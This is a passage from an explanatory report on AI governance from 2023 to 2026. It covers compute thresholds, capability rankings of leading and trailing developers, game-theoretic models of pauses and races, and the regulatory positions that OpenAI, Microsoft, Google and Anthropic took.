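# Who accepts binding limits on AI: leading and trailing developers and states, 2023–2026

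## Who leads, who trails, and what counts as binding restraint

Binding restraint on artificial intelligence is a limit, enforceable through a law, licence or treaty, on developing or releasing AI systems. It became a practical question in 2023, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, in March 2023. Over the next four years, AI developers and governments disagreed over whether the state should license such models, cap the computation used to train them, or pause their development. Some of the companies with the best models asked for rules while others fought them, and positions shifted as the technology changed.

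One common explanation is that leading developers and states favour rules that keep them ahead, while those behind resist such rules. One could also argue that those behind should want rules that hold the leaders back. Testing either idea requires knowing how strict a proposed rule was and where the company or country stood in the race when it took its position.

### From a pledge to a pause

The mildest form of restraint is a voluntary pledge. A company might promise to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, but no authority can punish it for stopping. Keeping the promise puts the company at a disadvantage, since a rival that never signed can release sooner. A disclosure duty is legally binding and requires the developer to publish, or give to an authority, some account of its model, its safety plans or its accidents. This takes lawyers and engineers, and a company of fifty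 people needs nearly as many of them as a company of five thousand, so the small company feels the expense more. Even so, the duty does little to restrain developers, because they may carry on as before once they have disclosed.

Mandatory testing delays a model's release because the developer must first run certain tests or let outsiders run them. The delay most harms the company with the newest model, whose lead may be only a few months. Licensing goes further by barring anyone from training or releasing a model until an authority gives permission. The applicant pays for the procedure and risks a refusal, and its customers wait. Licensing is especially awkward for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer cannot recall those copies if an authority revokes the licence.

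A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Its severity depends on the rule, which might require only a short notice to a ministry or might require a licence. A threshold is near the severe end of the scale when the rule bans all training above it. Such a ban would heavily burden the few companies that could afford so large a training run and the firms that sell them chips, but it wouldn't affect companies that could never afford one.

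The most severe measure is a pause, which halts the development of more capable models for a fixed period or until some condition is met. If one country pauses alone, its developers may lose their lead to foreign rivals, whereas a pause by everyone takes away the trailing developers' chance to catch up. Both delay whatever benefits the next models would bring the public. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, appears more often in the proposals of 2026.

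A company that "supports regulation" could be at any point on this scale. It can back a disclosure duty and oppose a licence without contradicting itself, and much of the dispute over who is sincere comes from treating the two as the same.

### Counting computation

Compute thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

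training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in April 2025. It has 235 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 22 billion of them, so 22 billion is the number to use. With about 36 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which agrees with the figure that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists for the model. Against a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the line in the US executive order of October 2023, that is a little under 5 percent. Alibaba could have used twenty times as much computation and stayed below it. Anyone who put all 235 billion parameters into the formula would get 5.1 × 10^25, more than ten times too much, so it matters how a statute tells developers to count.

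Developers keep the inputs to many closed models secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, which grades its estimates by confidence, rates as "likely" its figures of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. It rates its figure of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as only "speculative". If these estimates are about right, a ceiling at 10^26 would have blocked Grok 3 and allowed GPT-5, although GPT-5 was clearly the better model. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about a ninetieth of Grok 3's computation and scored about the same on Epoch AI's general measure of capability. A compute ceiling therefore restricts whichever developer uses the most computation, and that developer may not have the most capable model.

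### Who was ahead, and when

That general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. No model has taken all of them, and the old tests are too easy for new models, so an average would be useless. Instead Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

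where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and a the steepness with which scores climb around that difficulty. Nobody sets D by hand. It follows from the overlaps, because many models have taken several of the same tests. The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For a sense of scale, when the index began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out. Models without such reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

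The first three rows of the table use scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. For the last row, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, at the top of the index, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Google's score comes from the newsletter's October issue, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The other scores in that row date from the spring and summer. Most of the companies are American, but Mistral is French, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese. The gap in months is the time since a US model first matched the best Chinese score of the day.

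| Date | In front | Close behind | Further back | US–China gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 (126) | None | Meta, LLaMA-65B (110) | No Chinese model in the data until June 2023 |
| End of June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | OpenAI, GPT-4o (129); Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro (127) | Alibaba, Qwen2-72B (125); DeepSeek-V2 (125); Meta, Llama 3-70B (123); Mistral, Mixtral 8x22B (121) | 4.7 points, 15 months |
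| End of June 2025 | OpenAI, o3-pro (148) | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (146) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (143); DeepSeek-R1 (142); xAI, Grok-3 mini (141); Alibaba, Qwen3-235B (140); Mistral Medium 3 (135); Meta, Llama 4 Maverick (133) | 5.5 points, 6 months |
| Early December 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (174); OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (about level) | Google, Gemini 4 Argon (166, October) | Moonshot, Kimi K3 (157, July); Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max (156, August); xAI, Grok 4.6 (156, August); Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 (155, August); DeepSeek V4 Pro (155, August); Mistral Medium 3.5 (143, April) | About 3 months, on a different index |

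Companies changed places so quickly that calling any of them a laggard means little without a date. In July 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2 was almost 7 points below GPT-4. Anthropic led a year later, was third a year after that, and by the end of 2026 was back at the top alongside OpenAI. Meta came within about a point of the lead in July 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B, but eleven months later it was more than 14 points behind. xAI has no model in the data before December 2024. Nine days after the mid-2025 cut-off it released Grok 4, which scored 146.9, 0.6 points short of the best score. By August 2026 xAI was 6 points behind.

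Small differences in score shouldn't carry much weight either. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is 146.0 to 151.3 for o3-pro and 144.1 to 147.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it isn't certain whether OpenAI or Google led in mid-2025, though Meta certainly trailed both.

Using data to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's newer scores extend the longest lag to 18 months, because no Chinese model matched GPT-4 on them until Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. But DeepSeek-V2, released 14 months after GPT-4, scores only 1.6 points below it, and Epoch AI's scores can change slightly when it adds new results, so the 14-month and 18-month figures conflict less than they seem to.

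China's gap has narrowed in months but hardly changed in points. It was 4.7 points in mid-2024, 5.5 in mid-2025 and 5.2 on 1 September 2026. In months, it fell from 15 to about six and then stayed there. The two measures differ because the best score rose so slowly in the year after GPT-4 that even a small shortfall in points meant a long delay. Once progress sped up, the same shortfall took far less time to make up.

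The most recent figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses the Progress Index of another evaluator, Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by then. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew only because another month passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so American open-weight developers trailed the open-weight leader by about three months.

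These lags may be underestimates. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, compared with three months and 7 points in its earlier measurement. It also notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to well-known benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this concern. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Since many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, the gap between the countries may also be understated. In cybersecurity, which matters more to governments than most skills, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months.

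### Where the rankings disagree

Even on capability alone, there is no single ranking. In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. By late October the overall scores were 169 and 166, so it is unwise to compare scores from different months. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar split in November on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first but was bad at software engineering.

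The choice of tests can even change how countries rank. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its launch in October. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot was therefore ahead of OpenAI and Google on that index. The same week, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place on Epoch AI's index.

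Developers rank differently again by computing power, revenue or users. xAI probably led in training computation in the summer of 2025, with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, although its models were near the front rather than leading. In mid-2024 Anthropic had the best model, but OpenAI had far more users and revenue. Meta came last of the eight developers in the mid-2025 row, but it could put its assistant into apps that billions of people use. The ranking that matters depends on the rule. A ceiling on computation restricts the company with the most chips, while a fixed cost is a heavier burden for companies with less revenue.

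All of these rankings leave out models that the public can't use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. On 31 March, Google took first place on the index with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6. When o3 was released, it scored 147.1, though OpenAI may have improved it since the announcement. The four-month wait for o3 was as long as the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Other models are released only to selected customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. A company knows what its own unreleased models can do, so it may be basing its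 decision on whether to support a limit on a rank that outsiders can't see.

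## What theory predicts for leaders and laggards

Game theory and the economics of regulation suggest several reasons why a company's or country's rank in AI might lead it to want or refuse limits. These reasons lead to four predictions about who will accept binding restraint, two of which contradict each other unless one distinguishes between kinds of restraint.

### How a lead pays for caution

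Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

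Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as the leader's safety is no higher than the point where these are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

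When enmity (e) is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A lead of 0.5 then allows the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. Close races are therefore more dangerous, while a leader who is far ahead can be careful without losing the race.

Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of information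 depends on how much luck there is in the race. In their model, the more capable side doesn't always win. Unless a small lead almost settles the outcome, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. They also report that in an earlier dynamic model by Stafford and others, a larger gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. The link between a large lead and caution is therefore weaker than the formula s = Δ/e suggests.

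### A pause between unequal rivals

Nobody in these models imposes a rule; each side simply chooses how careful to be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a pause directly into the game. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit organisation that called for a six-month pause in 2023, but readers can check the mathematics for themselves. Two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses or races, and five quantities decide what is best for it:

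- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled system, which both sides bear. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a lead settles the outcome.
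- s is safety. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant. A state that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. For a state i with a probability p of winning against a rival j, the expected payoff is

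p × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + (1 − p) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

The left-hand part covers the case in which the state wins, either safely or while causing a catastrophe. If its rival wins, the right-hand part applies, and the rival's safety level determines whether everyone suffers.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of C above which a state prefers to pause. The leader goes along with a mutual pause if

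C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it pauses even while the laggard races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The laggard's two thresholds are the same as the leader's, except that P replaces 1 − P. With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and the top two rows of the table show the resulting thresholds. The other rows change one quantity at a time.

| Case | Leader accepts a mutual pause | Laggard accepts a mutual pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses alone |
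|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Lead of 0.2 | Any C | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.4 |
| Lead of 0.2, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | Any C | 2.19 | 0.65 | 11.2 |
| Lead of 0.2, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Any C | 1.57 | 0.70 | 3.63 |

On these numbers, a leader accepts a mutual pause at any C once its lead passes about 0.14, even if losing control carries no extra penalty. With a lead of 0.2, for example, it has an 88 percent chance of winning if both sides pause. Racing against a paused laggard would raise that to 97 percent, but it would lose control in 15 percent of those wins, so its chance of a safe win would be 83 percent, lower than under a mutual pause. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if it alone races, so it accepts a mutual pause only if C is large.

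Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". When neither side has a lead, both race if C is below 1.59 (Preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86, each side does best by copying the other, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other (Trust). Above 8.86, each side pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). When one side has a lead of 0.2, the Trust world disappears. Both sides then race if C is below 1.35 and pause if it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it (Subversion).

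This gives the *freeze prediction*: leaders accept restraint that preserves the current ranking, and laggards refuse it. The prediction relies on how a mutual pause works in the model, where it makes everyone careful without letting the laggard catch up, and the leader still probably wins.

There is some evidence that people behave this way, but it is thin, and it concerns risk-taking in a game rather than opposition to a law. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but added to the player's risk of a setback at the end. Across 338 participants, those who were behind tended to play unsafe more often and those ahead less often. The effect of being ahead was barely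 statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and it depended on the player's move in the previous round. The researchers looked for this effect after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. A more robust finding was that people played unsafe after their opponent had done so.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It has only two states, and each chooses once, although real states can revise their policies every month. The race ends when one state wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Both states also share a single value of C, which seems the most serious omission for this report, because companies and governments openly disagree about how bad or likely a loss of control would be. A leader with a low C and a laggard with a high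 one could easily behave in ways that their ranks alone wouldn't suggest.

No one can read the real thresholds off a benchmark either. A lead of 0.2 means an 88 percent chance of winning, and it doesn't correspond to any number of points or months. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the perceived cost, C, is rising, but none of these measures C. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they say that the model doesn't predict a pause and that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to gain more by racing. They do show that a pause need not be against a state's interest.

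### Holding back only the leader

The same model gives the opposite prediction if the limit applies to only one side. With the lead still at 0.2 and C set to 2, the laggard's expected payoff is −0.20 if both sides race, because it will probably lose and may also suffer a catastrophe. If only the leader has to stop, the laggard's payoff rises to 0.21, which is also more than the 0.12 it would get from a mutual pause. The laggard should therefore welcome any rule that binds only the leader. The leader would get 0.88 from a mutual pause but only 0.51 from stopping alone. The resulting *catch-up prediction* is that laggards want the leader held back so that they can close the gap, and leaders refuse.

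How much a laggard could gain from a leader's halt depends on how the laggard makes progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. In an illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to absorb as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. A leader might therefore stop for a few months without losing its lead, though hardly for several years.

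A mutual pause doesn't keep the leader ahead indefinitely. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster either could advance by cheating. After 24 months, a follower that cheated could reach the leader's frozen position in 5.7 months instead of 12. Monitoring the follower closely enough to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and growth rates. The more important result is that a leader could reasonably accept a short mutual pause but refuse a long one.

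The leader might also deliberately let the laggard catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability outruns safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if this risk is low, but if it is high enough, there is a stable arrangement in which the follower always races and the leader may stop until safety research or the follower catches up. When the firms are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together at a safe speed.

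At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing from the start and 0.3396 by slowing down. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing at these risk levels can break down if firms hold new models back for too long before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

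The freeze and catch-up predictions conflict over any limit described only as "a pause", and which one applies depends on how the limit would affect the gap between leaders and laggards. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023 covered systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would formally have applied to everyone, but only OpenAI had publicly reached that level, so other companies could have spent the six months catching up. A compute ceiling works the same way for anyone still below it, whereas a halt to all training would keep the gap as it was.

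### Would a laggard stop first?

The laggard arguably has more reason to pause than the leader. If it is going to lose anyway, it is better off losing to a careful leader, and stopping visibly lets the leader slow down by removing its reason to hurry. This argument assumes that the laggard would rather see the leader win than suffer a catastrophe, and that finishing second would bring it little benefit.

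A laggard can sometimes gain by pausing first. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the laggard's thresholds are always higher than the leader's, but those formulas assume that both states move at the same time. Suppose instead that the laggard can commit itself first, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and C = 1. If both race, the laggard can expect −0.05. If it irrevocably pauses, the leader's best reply is to pause too, and the laggard gets 0.12. This depends on the pause being irrevocable, because once the leader has paused, the laggard could get 0.26 by starting again, and the leader knows it. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader would pause anyway, so the laggard gains nothing by going first.

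A laggard could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2022, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The laggard can still resume the race, so it can punish a leader that stops sharing. This makes the bargain more credible than a plain promise of payment, and neither side needs perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a distant laggard's threat to resume the race would not worry the leader, while a close laggard would be giving up a real chance of winning.

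A laggard that says "not unless you share" is setting a condition for accepting restraint, so its refusal doesn't clearly confirm the freeze prediction.

### When rank drops out

Some models explain racing without any leader or laggard. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, considered two identical countries that each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated rate. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, and a country that keeps to the normal rate while its rival accelerates has only a probability x of being first. The result depends on whether

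(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, that gain is 1.8. When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 6 each, when they would have got 7 each by staying careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country's sensible choice leaves both worse off. When c is 3, a country that accelerates alone does worse than if it had stayed careful. Two careful countries can then stay careful, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too.

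Abraham and colleagues also model repeated play, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. In each round the decisive technology has some chance of arriving, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. With c = 1 and a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, cooperation is stable if careful development earns 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, it must earn 0.8 more. Agreeing on restraint should therefore become harder as the decisive technology gets closer.

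Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that each country would rather hold back from a race to superintelligence as long as it trusts the other to do the same, which means the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to prevent it, and losing control of it would threaten its maker's survival. Even a success could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. In the paper's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back exceeds one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect.

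The argument depends heavily on those numbers, and Katzke and Futerman give an example that leads to the opposite conclusion. A country that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, but a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it first if it holds back, will build it. The dispute over whether countries face a dilemma or a trust game is fundamentally about what they believe. But if either model is right, two countries with the same fears should take the same stance, and whether a country leads or trails would explain very little.

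### Fixed costs and convenient allies

Companies also have commercial reasons to like or dislike rules, separate from any concern about catastrophe. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, especially when it keeps newcomers out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. This can happen when the rule raises smaller competitors' costs more.

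Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork. A large firm has 100 million customers who each pay $100 a year, and a small firm has 500,000 customers at the same price. The law costs the large firm 20 cents per customer, or 0.2 percent of its revenue, and the small firm $40 per customer, or 40 percent. If the small firm had been making a $10 million annual profit, it would now lose $10 million a year and have to raise its price by $20 to break even, assuming no customers left.

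If the small firm closes and the large firm earns $50 a year from each customer it picks up, the large firm needs 400,000 of them, or four-fifths of the small firm's customers, to recover its own $20 million. It may not win that many. But if ten such firms close, it needs only 8 percent of their customers. The *fixed-cost prediction* is therefore that large incumbents favour rules whose cost is the same for every firm, and small firms oppose them.

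If the law applies only above a compute threshold that the small firms never reach, the large firm pays $20 million and drives nobody out, so it has no reason of this kind to support the law. The fixed-cost prediction also depends on a firm's size, not its rank in capability. In mid-2025, Meta was large but trailing. If a licence had frozen capabilities and carried a heavy fixed cost, the freeze prediction is that Meta would have opposed it, while the fixed-cost prediction is that Meta would have supported it.

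A company's profit from a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the company is insincere, though critics of AI regulation have often alleged regulatory capture. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. An AI company might have both kinds of motive, and its support for a law that serves both its profits and its principles doesn't show which came first. Better evidence would come from cases in which a company supports a rule that would remove its advantage, or drops its principles when they become expensive.

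### Fixing the test in advance

One way to find such cases is to look for actors whose rank has changed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an actor that falls from 0.2 ahead to 0.2 behind takes on the laggard's thresholds. With C = 2, it should go from accepting a mutual pause to refusing one. The *rank-change prediction* is that an actor that moves from behind to ahead, or the reverse, changes its stance accordingly. But with C = 5, the actor that fell behind would accept the pause in either position, so an actor that is sufficiently afraid of the technology should keep its stance when its rank changes.

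Together, these predictions can explain any stance, which makes them useless for testing whether rank matters. A leader's support for a pause can be explained as an attempt to preserve its lead, and its opposition as a fear of being caught. A laggard's support or opposition is just as easy to explain. Testing the theory requires classifying each rule by its effect on the gap and on costs before looking at who supported it, and deciding in advance what would count as a failure.

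| Prediction | Rules to which it applies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Limits that stop everyone where they stand | A leader refuses such a limit, or a laggard asks for one |
| Catch-up | Limits that stop or slow only whoever is in front | A leader asks for such a limit, or a laggard fights one that would leave it free to continue |
| Fixed-cost | Duties that cost every firm about the same, with no exemption for small ones | A large firm fights such a duty, or a small firm supports it |
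| Rank-change | Similar rules, before and after an actor changes places | The stance stays the same after the change, or shifts while the rank stays the same |

Some cases require judgement. A promise to pause "if everyone else does" counts as support for a universal limit, but it isn't evidence either way about a one-sided limit. Where two developers' scores are too close to separate, neither should count as the leader. A position on a bill deserves more weight than a speech, since a speaker risks almost nothing by giving one. A laggard's request for a universal pause has to count against the freeze prediction. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues allow for such a request when C is high, but fear of the technology, rather than rank, would then explain it.

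One wrong case wouldn't refute a prediction about a dozen companies and several governments. But there are usually only two possible stances on a given rule, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and each prediction has to do clearly better than that.

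## Frontier developers that asked to be regulated

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licences. He wanted the agency to enforce safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and he wanted independent experts to audit the companies. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. OpenAI had by far the best public model at the time.

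Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also told Washington that year that AI needed regulation, but they didn't all want the same kind.

### Four requests in 2023

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out OpenAI's longer-term view in *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects, order audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit capability growth to "a certain rate per year", an early version of what others later called pacing. They rejected a full stop, arguing that building such systems gets cheaper every year and that preventing it would take something like global surveillance. Projects below a high threshold would need no licence or audit, which weakens the charge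 that OpenAI wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, published its blueprint, *Governing AI*, on 25 May. The blueprint divided AI into layers, with existing laws and agencies covering applications, such as a program that screens job candidates. To get a licence, developers of the most capable models would have to assess risks and test each model before release. The data centres that ran those models would also need a licence. Microsoft owned one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so confining the strongest models to licensed data centres could have raised its costs but also brought it customers.

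Google disagreed about who should regulate AI. In comments to the US Commerce Department in June, it argued against a "Department of AI" and preferred that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, advise the regulators that already oversaw banks, hospitals and other industries, since they understood how AI could go wrong there. This approach suits a diagnostic tool better than a general model that might help someone build a weapon, because no sector regulator is responsible for that risk. The companies probably agreed that the danger was real, since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the same one-sentence public warning about the risk of extinction from AI as Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

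Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee in July. He warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models, and to require new models to pass rigorous tests, including some run by outsiders, before release. He said the science of testing was immature and needed public money.

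The fixed-cost prediction, that large firms favour uniform burdens and small ones oppose them, doesn't fit these requests well. Google was far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic and resisted a new regulator. Anthropic was small and trailed OpenAI, yet it asked for compulsory tests. Microsoft fits the prediction better. But the companies took these positions in speeches and policy papers, which required them to give up little.

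### Why Anthropic settled for disclosure

By 2025 Anthropic was asking for less than Amodei had asked of the Senate. It backed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and in early 2026 Illinois's SB 315. Amodei describes all of these as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He gave his reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it wasn't clear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have demanded useless work and missed the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He warned that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort could easily go to things that turned out to matter little. A legislature can't rewrite a statute in a few weeks, as a company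 can its own policy. Disclosure would meanwhile produce the evidence for a better law.

Another reason was political. Most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and Amodei writes that disclosure laws, chip controls and better data on jobs "felt like all that was possible".

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes this order of events. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass SB 53, a fairly light law. If Amodei is right that binding rules might become necessary within a year, waiting for evidence means betting that Congress will move much faster than it ever has on AI. The objection is fair, and Amodei's own history strengthens it. He asked for compulsory testing in July 2023, so he can't have thought then that it was too early to ask. Anthropic trailed its competitors when he made that request, and it was at or near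 the top when he returned to it in 2026.

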